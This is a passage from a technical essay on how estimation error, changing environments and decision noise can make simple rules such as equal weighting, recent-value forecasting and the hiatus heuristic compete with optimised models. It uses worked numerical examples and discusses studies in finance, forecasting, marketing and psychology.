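Scaled to add up to 100%, these weights are 635% and −535%. The investor should sell the second asset short, for more than five times their wealth, and put the proceeds into the first. They expect a return of 14.4% from this portfolio but will earn 8% on average, with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

The error is so costly because the two assets are highly correlated. The difference between their returns looks like a nearly riskless profit, so the optimiser takes a very large position in it. With a correlation of 0.5, the same mistaken estimate would lead to weights of 59% and 41%. Errors in the covariances are similarly harmful. If the returns really were 9% and 8% and the true correlation were 0.95, the right weights would be 165% and −65%, but an investor who estimated the correlation at 0.99 would still choose 635% and −535%.

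An error of one percentage point is small for the stock market. With a volatility of 20%, an average return estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of 6.3 points, and reducing this to one point would take 400 years of data. *Measuring the risk or reducing it, that is the question* (Uberti, 2026) cites a finding that errors in expected returns do about ten times as much damage as errors in variances and twenty times as much as errors in covariances. It also notes that the finance researcher Richard Michaud called the problem "error maximization".

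### Equal shares against 14 optimisers

The 1/N rule divides the money equally among the N available assets. It needs no estimates, so it has no estimation errors to magnify. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared it with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. The comparison covered the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation), the certainty-equivalent return (the sure return an investor would value as much as the portfolio), and the amount of trading. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures.

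Researchers had designed most of the models compared with 1/N to cope with estimation error, using shrinkage, Bayesian priors, bans on short selling, or ignoring expected returns. According to the 2006 draft, a portfolio that minimises variance without short selling had the best Sharpe ratios, but its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant in any of the seven data sets.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the plain Markowitz model would need to beat 1/N. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50. Investors usually work with 60 or 120 months. In simulations, the more sophisticated models also needed very long records. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes a popular retelling by Gigerenzer, in which investors with fifty funds would have to wait about five hundred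 years.

These numbers depend heavily on how good 1/N happens to be. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derived an approximation that makes this visible. With many assets and T months of data, the plug-in portfolio achieves a fraction

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)], where η = N/T,

of the best possible Sharpe ratio S. Take a best ratio of 0.5 a year, or 0.144 a month, which is close to that of the US market. With 25 assets and 120 months, the plug-in portfolio then achieves only 27% of it. If 1/N achieves 85%, the optimiser needs about 3,200 months to catch up, in line with the earlier result. But if 1/N achieved only 50%, about 430 months would be enough. DeMiguel and colleagues say much the same when they list the conditions that favour optimising: a long record, a best portfolio that is far better than 1/N, and few assets. They do not recommend 1/N as an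 investment strategy, only as a benchmark that any more elaborate method should have to beat.

Yuan and Zhou also explain why 1/N is often close to the best portfolio. Suppose that each asset's return depends on a single shared factor, such as the overall market, plus risks specific to that asset. Holding many assets in equal amounts averages out these specific risks and leaves an investment in the factor, which is the best portfolio in such a market. In simulations, 1/N achieved 81% of the best Sharpe ratio with five assets, 98% with 50 and 99% with 100.

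Real stocks do not fit this picture perfectly. When Yuan and Zhou sorted the S&P 500 stocks into groups by size and chose the best weights in hindsight, the Sharpe ratio was 0.97 with 10 groups and 1.63 with 100, compared with about 0.55 for 1/N. They take this as evidence that more than one factor affects returns. However, weights chosen in hindsight are subject to the optimizer's curse. Even if 0.55 were the best possible ratio, fitting weights to the 778 months of data would produce an apparent ratio of about 0.7 with 10 groups and 1.5 with 100, assuming normal returns that are independent from month to month. There is probably still some real advantage over 1/N, but it is much smaller than the raw difference.

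### Mixing equal and optimised weights

Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, replied to DeMiguel and colleagues by combining the two approaches. Their portfolio puts a share δ into an optimised portfolio and 1 − δ into 1/N. If A is the loss from holding 1/N, which is biased but has no variance, and B is the loss from errors in unbiased optimised weights, the mixture's expected loss is

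(1 − δ)²A + δ²B.

The best share is δ = A / (A + B), which is the shrinkage formula again. As with the regression weights, the best mixture outperforms both extremes, but the investor has to estimate the share.

Tu and Zhou tested this in simulated markets with 25 assets. The table gives the results as certainty-equivalent returns, in per cent a year. In the first market, a single factor explains all expected returns. The second has three factors and some mispriced assets. The Kan–Zhou rule is a more cautious optimiser that also puts some money in the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance.

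| Portfolio | One factor, 120 months | One factor, 240 months | Three factors, 120 months | Three factors, 240 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 4.17 | 4.17 | 14.60 | 14.60 |
| 1/N | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Plug-in | −85.72 | −25.81 | −81.09 | −17.11 |
| Plug-in mixed with 1/N | 1.68 | 2.95 | 3.84 | 6.15 |
| Kan–Zhou | −2.15 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 5.12 |
| Kan–Zhou mixed with 1/N | 3.71 | 3.77 | 5.09 | 6.06 |

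In every case, mixing avoids the plug-in portfolio's very poor performance. Whether the mixture also beats 1/N depends on the market. In the one-factor market, 1/N is so close to the optimum that estimation isn't worthwhile. In the three-factor market, 1/N misses most of the available return, and the better mixture beats it with ten years of data. On real data, the Kan–Zhou mixture beat 1/N in five of seven data sets when Tu and Zhou used ten years of past returns, and in six when they used twenty.

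Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the research design of DeMiguel and colleagues put mean-variance optimisation at an inherent disadvantage. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (Chen and Cai, 2025) summarises their case. When Kirby and Ostdiek made the optimiser aim for the same expected return as 1/N, it beat 1/N on most of the same data sets before trading costs. They also proposed two strategies that beat 1/N even after costs. One relies only on estimates of each asset's volatility, and the other on estimates of its reward-to-risk ratio.

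These two strategies are fairly simple, since they leave out much of what a full optimiser would use. Leaving out estimates of returns also helped in Chen and Cai's own tests on cryptocurrencies. Most portfolios that used only estimates of risk beat 1/N, while those that also used estimates of returns did worse than 1/N. Deep-learning forecasts of returns did not improve the choice of assets, and they changed so much from one period to the next that they led to expensive trading.

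Yuan and Zhou tested mixtures on stocks grouped by company size, using 30 years of past data for each decision. Mixing 1/N with the estimated minimum-variance portfolio raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.54 to 0.73 with five groups and from 0.72 to 0.92 with twenty. Mixing brought no gain with 100 groups, and shorter records were not enough to beat 1/N. Doing better with many assets requires information beyond past returns. Adding strategies based on known market anomalies, such as links between company characteristics and returns, raised the ratio from 0.73 to 1.97. But Yuan and Zhou warn that such anomalies tend to weaken over time. Many became known because they had done well, so some of the gain probably comes from selection.

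Researchers who propose a new portfolio rule can also be subject to the curse if they test it on only a few data sets. To avoid this, Li, in a doctoral paper, compared 1/N with 13 rules that others had reported to be better, using many data sets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison by DeMiguel and colleagues and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. The replies have shown that optimisation can beat 1/N when the investor restrains it and has enough data, but they haven't produced a method that does so reliably across markets.

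### When equal weights are exactly right

An agent that averages several forecasts faces the same problem as an investor, with forecast errors in place of returns. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for equal weights to have the lowest variance. Let C now be the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. The agent wants the weights w that minimise wᵀCw and add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one forecast to another must make no difference, so every entry of Cw must be the same. With equal weights, each entry of Cw is the total of one row of C divided by N. Equal weights are therefore optimal exactly when all the rows of C have the same total. Equivalently, the vector of all ones is an eigenvector of C, meaning that multiplying it by C only rescales it. Feng and colleagues call this condition the Golden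 Criterion.

The forecasts need not be equally accurate. Here is an invented example with three of them.

| | A | B | C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Forecast A has the largest error variance, 4, but its errors are less correlated with those of the other forecasts, which exactly offsets the larger variance. The plain average has an error variance of 18/9 = 2. Reducing A's weight to 20% and giving B and C 40% each would raise this to 2.08.

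Since real matrices rarely meet the condition exactly, Feng and colleagues combine equal and optimised weights by what they call adaptive shrinkage. They estimate the optimised weights in one period and then use a later period to find the share λ of equal weights that would have given the smallest squared error. If a is the average squared error of equal weights in the later period, b that of the optimised weights, and c the average product of their errors, the best share is

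λ = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c),

cut off at 0 and 1. With a = 1, b = 1.6 and c = 0.9, for example, λ is 0.7/0.8, or about 88% equal weights. The later period is essential. In the period that produced the optimised weights, they have the lowest error by construction, and λ would always be 0.

Feng and colleagues used this method to predict how far US stocks would outperform Treasury bills, combining forecasts from 13 economic indicators. They tested it on data from January 2007 to August 2019, against a benchmark of predicting the historical average every time. For forecasts one month ahead, adaptive shrinkage reduced the squared error by up to 5.41%, and it beat the benchmark however the earlier data were divided. Equal weights alone and optimised weights alone both did worse than the historical average. At three and six months, several methods performed similarly, but a method that gives more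 weight to recently accurate forecasts usually did best, with reductions of 5% and 13%. At 12 and 24 months, optimised weights did best, especially those estimated from the most recent data. There is very little evidence for the long-range results, however, because the test period contains only six separate spans of 24 months.

In the example that Feng and colleagues examine most closely, the chosen share of equal weights, λ, exceeded 0.9 in 66% of the one-month forecasts and 85% of the three-month forecasts. They conclude that real covariance matrices are often close to the Golden Criterion at short horizons and further from it at longer ones. However, the optimised weights in this example came from only six months of data on 13 forecasts, so they would be very unreliable whatever the true matrix was. That alone would push λ toward 1.

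Their more direct check is whether the errors' largest common component affects all the forecasts about equally. It does at short horizons, probably because no indicator predicts much of next month's return, so all the forecasts miss the same surprises. But a large shared error does not make equal weights optimal. Suppose two forecasts share an error with a variance of 100 and have separate errors with variances of 1 and 3. The row totals are nearly equal, at 201 and 203, but the best weights are 75% and 25%. The shared error remains whatever the weights are, so only the separate errors determine the best ones. However, the shared error makes the choice of weights almost irrelevant. The best weights give a total variance of 100.75, compared with 101 for equal weights, and an agent that has to estimate the weights could easily lose more than that difference of 0.25.

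When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, adaptive shrinkage still performed best at one month, but forecasts became noticeably less accurate overall. The 5.41% from the earlier data was the best of several results, so we would expect some decline even if the market had not changed.

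## Environments that change over time

In a changing environment, an agent that uses more old observations gets an estimate that is less noisy but more out of date. The best compromise depends on how fast the environment changes, which the agent can easily misjudge.

### How far back to look

Suppose a baker wants to know the current level of demand for bread. The level follows a random walk, moving up or down each day by a random step with variance q. Actual sales differ from the level by random noise with variance r. The baker estimates today's level by averaging sales over the last n days, including today.

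Noise contributes r/n to the mean squared error, and the steps contribute the rest. Only today's sales reflect the latest step, so the average misses a fraction (n − 1)/n of it. It misses (n − 2)/n of the step before, and so on. Adding up the squares of these fractions and multiplying by q gives a total of

error = r/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n).

With r = 12 and q = 1, the error is 6.25 for a two-day window, 3.53 for six days and 4.51 for twelve. Six days is the best window. In general, the best n is close to √(3r/q), so the window should be longer when sales are noisier and shorter when change is faster.

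A six-day average gives full weight to sales from five days ago and none to those from six days ago. The Kalman filter, the optimal method for a random walk, reduces the weights gradually. Each day the baker moves the old estimate a fraction K of the way toward the new sales figure. If yesterday's estimate had an error variance of 3, today's step in the random walk raises it to 4, and the best K is 4 / (4 + 12) = 1/4, by the same formula as for shrinkage. Using the new figure lowers the variance to ¾ × 4 = 3. The filter's error variance therefore settles at 3, somewhat better than the six-day average's 3.53.

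Suppose the baker wrongly believes that demand hardly moves, with q = 0.01. The filter designed for that belief has a K of only 0.028 and takes 24 days to absorb half of any change. The baker would calculate its error as 0.34, but the true error is 17.0. A simpler method does not help if the baker tunes it to the same belief. The best window would seem to be 60 days, which has a true error of 19.7. An arbitrarily chosen ten-day window has an error of 4.05.

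| Method | Error if q is really 1 | Error if q is really 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's sales only | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Average of 6 days | 3.53 | 2.02 |
| Average of 10 days | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| Average of 60 days | 19.7 | 0.40 |
| Filter designed for q = 1 | 3.0 | 1.73 |
| Filter designed for q = 0.01 | 17.0 | 0.34 |

The ten-day habit protects the baker because it does not depend on the false belief. When the belief is true, though, the habit has an error of 1.23 instead of 0.34. Assuming too little change adds 14 to the error, while assuming too much adds only 1.4. A baker who thinks both values of q are equally likely, and must choose one method, would do better with the filter designed for q = 1, which has an average error of 2.36, than with the ten-day habit, at 2.64.

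The false belief is also fairly easy to discover. If q were 0.01, the errors in the filter's forecasts of the next day's sales would have a variance of about 12.4. Their actual variance is 30, and a baker who records the errors should notice the difference within a few months.

### Forecasting from the latest figure alone

The shortest possible window contains only the latest observation. It does poorly in the bakery, although its error of 12 is still lower than that of the filter based on the false belief. It has a lower error than every longer average when q is more than twice r, so it suits quantities that change a lot from one period to the next and that the agent can measure accurately.

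Flu is probably an example of a changing environment. Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) report the share of the previous week's doctor visits that concerned flu. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that predicts the same share for the current week. They compared it with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share from people's web searches. Google's engineers had selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted their weights to data from 2003 to 2007. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

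Google's model had learned from years in which flu came in winter, and it missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009. The engineers then expanded the model to about 160 variables. Between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google shut it down in 2015. The latest-figure rule picked up the swine flu a week late. A rule that predicted the figure from the same week a year earlier would not have done so, and its average error was 0.73.

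The comparison somewhat favored the latest-figure rule. Before Friday, the newest CDC report covers the week before last, whereas Google updated its estimate daily. The main test also used the CDC's final figures, which can differ from those it first publishes. With the first published figures, the rule's error rises to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. A regression that predicts from the latest figure and refits its two weights every week has a slightly lower error than the rule, at 0.24, so estimating weights did not cause Google's problem.

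Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, attributes the success of repeating the latest value to adaptability instead of simplicity. Suppose a quantity varies around a fixed mean with variance r, and the mean then shifts by d without the forecaster noticing. Forecasts based on the old mean have a mean squared error of r before the shift and r + d² after it. Repeating the latest value has an error of 2r, because last period's noise is added to this period's, but it recovers one period after the shift. From then on it is the better method if d is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Always predicting the same fixed value is even simpler, but it doesn't adapt to shifts.

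Repeating the latest value adapts to a shift in level but not to steady growth. In an epidemic that doubles every week, it always predicts half the true number of cases. In their *Reply to commentaries* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore tested a second rule, which assumes that this week's change will equal last week's. On the flu data, this rule had a slightly lower average error than the original but a higher percentage error, probably because extrapolating a change magnifies noise. The forecast is twice the latest figure minus the one before, so its noise has a variance of 4r + r = 5r instead of r.

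Google searches contained information that the latest flu figure lacks. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* describes a model that combines past flu levels with Google Flu Trends and constantly updates the weights of both. On new data, adding Google's estimates reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model used for each update. The main fault of Google Flu Trends was therefore probably that its weights stayed the same for years while people's searches changed, for instance when news reports made healthy people curious about flu.

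The wider evidence on forecasting is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. Castle replies that a highly complex model won the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. The writer William Sherden found that economists' forecasts beat simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending, did worse for volatile ones such as interest rates, and did about equally well in between. His findings fit the bakery example better than a general claim for either simple or complex methods does.

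### When a customer has stopped buying

Shops face a similar problem because customers rarely announce that they are leaving. Someone who bought every week for three years and then stopped has an excellent record, but most of it is out of date. Many managers treat a customer as active only if they have bought something within a fixed number of months, a rule researchers call the hiatus heuristic.

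Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim tested the rule in 2008 against the Pareto/NBD model, a standard statistical model. It assumes that each customer buys at random at their own rate until they leave for good at some unobserved time. Managers at an airline and a clothing retailer used a cutoff of nine months. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for the model. At the clothing retailer the figures were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD shop the two methods tied.

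This is surprising because the rule ignores how often each customer used to buy, which matters. If customers leave at a rate of 5% a month, Bayes' rule implies that someone who used to buy once a month on average is more likely to have left than stayed after 2.9 months of silence. For someone who used to buy once every ten months, the cut-off is 9.2 months. A nine-month rule is therefore almost exactly right for the occasional buyer but about six months too slow for the frequent one. It can still do well if few customers have been silent for a length of time between nine months and their own Bayesian cut-off.

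*Prediction with Smart Data* describes tests of the hiatus rule on 60 data sets from business, weather, sports, medicine and other areas. The rule beat complex algorithms on many of them. Small samples explained little of its advantage, unlike in the tests of take-the-best. The rule did well mainly because the time since the last event carried most of the useful information, and giving the algorithms more variables did not improve their predictions.

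But the choice of cut-off matters a great deal. Holtrop and Wieringa (2020), in *Timing Customer Reactivation Initiatives*, studied a seller of greeting cards and gifts that counted customers as inactive after two months. Managers had picked this cut-off by intuition, without looking at purchase data, and the rule performed poorly. With a cut-off of 13 months, the rule could compete with many of the statistical models. Holtrop and Wieringa chose 13 months because it worked best in the test period itself, but they gave most of the rival models the same advantage.

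Their own method did better than both versions of the rule. It is based on the control charts used in factories, where engineers intervene only when a measurement leaves its normal range. Here the measurement is the time since a customer's last purchase, and the normal range depends on that customer's own buying pattern. A long gap since the last purchase therefore triggers a signal for a frequent buyer but not for an occasional one.

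In a field test with 16,790 customers, the firm e-mailed one group when the chart gave a signal, e-mailed a second group after two months, and left a third group alone. In the following two months, 63.5% of the first group bought something, compared with 61.6% of the second and 60.0% of the third. The chart's advantage over the two-month rule was barely statistically significant, and the firm did not test the 13-month rule. Even so, an untuned rule offers no protection if its setting is far from what the environment requires. The baker's ten-day habit worked because ten days happened to be reasonable for both rates of change.

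### Uncertainty that nobody can list

The baker and the shop know what kind of change to expect, even if they misjudge its speed. In 1985, Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam considered a harder case, which they called extended uncertainty, where an animal meets situations that no list of possibilities would have contained. They argued that the best response is coarse behaviour, in which the animal follows rigid rules, ignores many cues and does not adjust even to some changes it could predict. On this view, an animal that seems to miss opportunities may be following a rule that suits a wider range of conditions than the observer has considered.

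A small calculation, which is not theirs, shows how this can work. Suppose that the best action varies around its usual value with a variance of 4, and that a cue indicates it with an error variance of 1. By the shrinkage formula, the animal should adjust its behaviour by 4/5 of what the cue suggests, which reduces its mean squared error by 3.2. Now suppose that unforeseen circumstances raise the cue's error variance to 12. The best adjustment drops to a quarter of what the cue suggests and reduces the error by only 1. If attending to the cue does as much harm as adding 2 to the mean squared error, the animal should now ignore it. The economist Ronald Heiner reached a similar conclusion by considering the agent's own mistakes in using a response.

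This result depends on what the surprises affect. If they make the best action more variable but leave the cue reliable, the animal should respond more strongly. In the original example, raising the variance of the best action from 4 to 15 raises the best adjustment from 80% to 94%. Similarly, the baker should give the newest sales figure more weight when demand changes faster. Unlisted change therefore favours inflexible behaviour only when it mainly weakens the link between the cues and the right response.

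The argument also needs some process that selects coarse rules, because an animal cannot weigh possibilities that it cannot list. Natural selection can do this over many generations, provided that future surprises harm fine-tuned behaviour about as much as past ones did. The coarse rule must also work when a surprise comes, and it may not. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which leads them to the water on a natural beach but inland on one with street lamps.

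According to a passage reposted by Value Investing World (2017), animals newly placed in a laboratory often respond less precisely to stimuli and eat a less selective diet than they do in the wild. This gives the theory some support, but an animal that does not yet know what food is available also has good reason to sample widely. Researchers would have to see whether the animals become choosier as they learn about their surroundings to tell the two explanations apart.

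### Simple and complex models in new conditions

The same idea applies to statistical models fitted in one place or period and used in another. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition under which the simpler model performs better. They split the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome into a linear part, which stays the same everywhere, and a nonlinear part, such as curves and thresholds, which may differ between environments. A flexible model learns both parts in the first environment, while a linear model learns only the shared part.

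Suppose the nonlinear part adds 10 points to the risk score of a group of patients at the hospital that supplied the data, but only 4 points at a new hospital. At the new hospital, the linear model, which leaves out the nonlinear part, is 4 points too low, while the flexible model, which adds the full 10 points, is 6 points too high. If a fraction a of the nonlinear part carries over, the squared errors are proportional to a² for the linear model and (1 − a)² for the flexible one, so the linear model is better when a is less than 1/2. In the general version, a measures how far the new nonlinear part points in the same direction as the old one, and it can be negative.

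This calculation assumes that both models learned their parts perfectly. With limited data, the flexible model usually has more estimation error, which raises the threshold. If the extra squared estimation error is 20% of the squared size of the nonlinear part, the linear model has the lower error whenever a is below 0.6.

Lin and colleagues also explain why relationships might change in this way. A hospital's records only partly reflect a patient's true state, so a model uses combinations of recorded facts as stand-ins for unrecorded ones. A change of equipment, staff or policy can alter what these combinations indicate, even if the underlying disease is the same. However, the linear part can change for the same reason, and then the linear model is not protected from the change. The result assumes that the linear part stays the same, and Lin and colleagues give no data on how often this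 is true.

The result also compares only two extremes, and as with shrinkage, a model in between can beat both. At the new hospital, adding 4 points instead of 0 or 10 would be exactly right. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend considering models of intermediate complexity and testing them on whole hospitals or periods not used to fit them. A random split of one hospital's records cannot show how much of a pattern will hold at other hospitals or in other periods.

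Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, makes a broader claim with more evidence. The paper scores 15 fields on five indicators, including how stable they are over time and how much data they offer. It predicts that simple models will win in changing fields and complex ones in stable fields, and reports that this was correct in 13 of the 15. But in changing fields, a simple model can count as the winner because it loses less accuracy under new conditions, even if the complex model remains more accurate.

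This happened when Lukas analysed predictions of death for 68,546 intensive care stays. Each score in the table is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | 2008–2014 (data used for fitting) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression with 9 patient facts | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

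The neural network was more accurate in all three periods. Lukas nevertheless rates logistic regression as better because its score ended about where it began, while the network's fell by 0.194. By that standard, a model that gives every patient the same risk would also beat the network, because it would always score 0.5. The network's score of 0.954 was measured on the same stays it learned from, so much of the later drop may be due to overfitting, which would have lowered its score on new patients even if nothing in the hospital had changed.

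Recounting by accuracy in the worst period weakens the result. Among the ten changing fields, the simple model leads in six, the complex model leads in three, and they tie at 0.65 in one, which Lukas also credited to the simple model. The prediction is then correct in 11 of the 15 fields instead of 13. Five of those 11 are stable fields, such as board games and protein structure, where everyone already knew that complex models had won.

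Some of the evidence favours simple models. Lukas also fitted six models to loans from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on later ones. The most complex, a transformer neural network, scored 0.720 on the data used for fitting but only 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. A logistic regression using eight facts about each loan improved over the same period and reached at least 0.694. Here the simple model was slightly more accurate after conditions had changed.

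### Bet-hedging

An agent that knows exactly how its environment varies can still do badly if it maximises the wrong average. Biologists study this in populations that reproduce from year to year. Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. One type of plant multiplies its numbers by 4 in a good year and by 0.1 in a bad one, while another multiplies its numbers by 1.2 and 1.1. The first type is riskier but has a much higher arithmetic mean, 2.05 compared with 1.15.

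But growth multiplies over time. One good and one bad year together multiply the risky type by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the safe type by 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. After ten good and ten bad years, one plant of the risky type has become 0.0001 plants, so the type has almost certainly died out, while one plant of the safe type has become 16.

The average is still arithmetically correct. After 20 years, the expected number of risky plants per original plant is 2.05²⁰, or about 1.7 million. More than half of this comes from a run of 20 good years, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The risky type needs at least 14 good years out of 20 to finish ahead of the safe type, which has about a 6% chance of happening.

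Biologists call it bet-hedging when a type accepts a lower average in exchange for less variation between years. Bet-hedging is also a case of expected-utility maximisation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a population's growth over many years depends on the average logarithm of its yearly factors, which is −0.46 for the risky type and 0.14 for the safe one. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of growth would also choose the safe type, so bet-hedging outperforms only an agent that maximises the expected number of descendants.

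The result holds only if a bad year hits all members of a type together. If each plant's luck were independent of the others', a large population of the risky type would more than double every year, and the plain average would be the right measure.

Calculation can also improve on playing safe. Suppose a plant produces a mixture of offspring, one third risky and two thirds safe. Its numbers multiply by 2.13 in good years and 0.77 in bad ones. If good and bad years are equally likely, this is equivalent to steady growth of 28% a year, compared with 15% for the safe type alone. Many desert plants hedge in a similar way by letting only some of their seeds sprout each year. However, the one-third share is close to optimal only for even odds, and if fewer than about 39% of years are good, the mixture falls behind the safe type, which grows whatever the odds are.

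## Errors made by the decision maker itself

An agent with accurate observations of an unchanging environment can still decide badly if it loses track while weighing the evidence, or responds when it shouldn't. It may be able to choose a procedure that is less affected by such errors, even if that means discarding good information or giving up a useful response.

### Counting the lower value for less

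Suppose someone compares two holiday destinations by weather, then cost, then culture, and keeps a running total for each in their head. Noise can affect the individual values (early noise), for example if they misjudge the weather in Bali, or the totals (late noise), for example if they misremember how far ahead Bali was.

*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people handle such comparisons by selective integration. On each attribute, the agent counts the higher value in full and multiplies the lower one by 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1. The agent adds up all the values in full when w = 0, as decision theory prescribes, and ignores the lower value on each attribute when w = 1.

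Their example has three options with the same three scores in different places.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Cost | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

An agent that adds up the scores is indifferent among the three. Now let w be 0.5. Compared with B, A scores higher on weather and cost, so its total is 20 + 15 + 5 = 40. B scores higher only on culture, so its total is 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each time by 40 to 32.5.

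These preferences form a cycle, which violates the first condition for expected-utility maximisation. The usual warning is that such an agent can become a money pump. If it pays a small fee for every exchange it likes, it will swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and will have paid three fees to end up with the option it started with.

### Why this can make choices more accurate

Tsetsos and colleagues simulated choices between two options with 12 samples of each. The better option's values averaged 100 and the other's 95, both with a standard deviation of 10, so the better option has the higher value in about 64% of the samples.

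Selective integration adds a large bonus to each of these wins. The lower value in a pair is usually around 90, so with w = 0.5 the winner gains about 45 points on the other option, on top of the real difference between them. The better option gets most of the bonuses, so its average lead grows by about 17 points per sample instead of 5. But the worse option gets the bonus in the other 36% of samples, so the lead also varies more. A normal approximation gives the following chances of choosing the better option when the late noise has a standard deviation of 15 per sample in each total.

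| | No late noise | Late noise |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 89% | 75% |
| w = 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| w = 1 | 85% | 84% |

Without late noise, adding up all the values is best, because any discounting of the lower value loses information. With late noise, the small leads that plain addition produces often disappear. Discounting the lower value exaggerates these leads, so they mostly survive, and this gain in robustness outweighs the lost information.

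The advantage shrinks when the values themselves become noisier, because winning a sample is then weaker evidence that an option is better. With a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the better option wins only 57% of the samples, and w = 0.5 beats w = 0 by about one percentage point. In the simulations, the best w also fell toward 0 as early noise increased.

Other defences could also work better than selective integration. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that amplifying both values equally might do so, but they assume that organisms lack the energy and computing capacity for it. In the example, multiplying every value by 4 before adding it would raise accuracy under late noise to 87%. An agent could avoid larger signals by first subtracting 75 from every value, which leaves averages of 100 and 80 after the multiplication. But it would need to know roughly what range to expect, and in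 the experiments the average height of the bars changed from trial to trial. The title's claim that irrationality is "optimal" therefore holds among procedures that differ only in w.

### What people did in the experiments

In the first experiment, 28 participants watched nine pairs of bars appear on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds, and then judged which side had the higher average. On some trials both sides had the same average, but one had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. Three such comparisons made up a cycle like the one between A, B and C. Participants picked the side that was taller more often in 61%, 63% and 62% of trials for the three comparisons.

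When the experimenters made all the bars on one side slightly taller, participants tended to pick that side, and they did so more reliably if it also had the taller bar in more of the pairs.

Participants might have been tallying, by counting how often each option won. To rule this out, Tsetsos and colleagues compared options that differ in how much their values vary. If one option has values of 20 and 10 and another has 15 and 15, each wins once, so counting wins produces a tie. Selective integration with w = 0.5 gives 25 to the variable option and 22.5 to the steady one. Participants also favored variability. Their accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the correct side had the more variable bars than when it had the steadier ones.

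Saving effort does not seem to be the reason either. People showed a similar preference for the frequent winner in a second experiment, which slowed the pace to one pair per second. In a third, the preference was stronger with 12 pairs of bars than with six, although the longer sequences gave people more information.

The first experiment showed each set of bars only once per comparison, which is too little to establish that any individual has cyclic preferences. In the fourth experiment, 21 participants therefore judged pairs of job candidates whose scores for intelligence, motivation and experience appeared as bars. Most saw each of the three critical comparisons 162 times. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C more than half the time should also choose A over C at least half the time. Eleven participants violated this requirement significantly, ten of them in the direction that selective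 integration predicts and one in the opposite direction.

A stricter test gives a weaker result. Imagine a person who ranks the candidates A, B, C on a third of the trials, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. The ranking is consistent on every trial, yet over the whole experiment this person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. No such mixture can make

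P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C)

greater than 1. One participant, with choice rates of 80%, 81% and 18%, reached 1.43, but only three of the 21 exceeded 1 significantly. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that nobody has a reason to change their taste in bar heights from one trial to the next. They also checked whether giving extra weight to the last bars could have produced the cycles, and found that it could not explain them. That makes changing tastes an unlikely explanation here, but the strict test on its own establishes cyclic preferences for only three people.

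If selective integration is a defence against late noise, people with more late noise should use it more. The researchers estimated late noise and w by fitting their model to each person's choices, and found correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 in the four experiments. The link is probably real rather than a product of estimating both from the same choices, because the correlation was only 0.03 when they fitted simulated participants whose late noise and w were unrelated. It is less certain that people adjust w to their noise, because no experiment changed anyone's late noise to see if w would change too.

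### Distorted scales for value and probability

People also distort values and probabilities. They usually treat each extra dollar as worth less than the one before, and give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If noise that the agent cannot remove affects every decision, an agent with distortions like these can come close to maximising reward.

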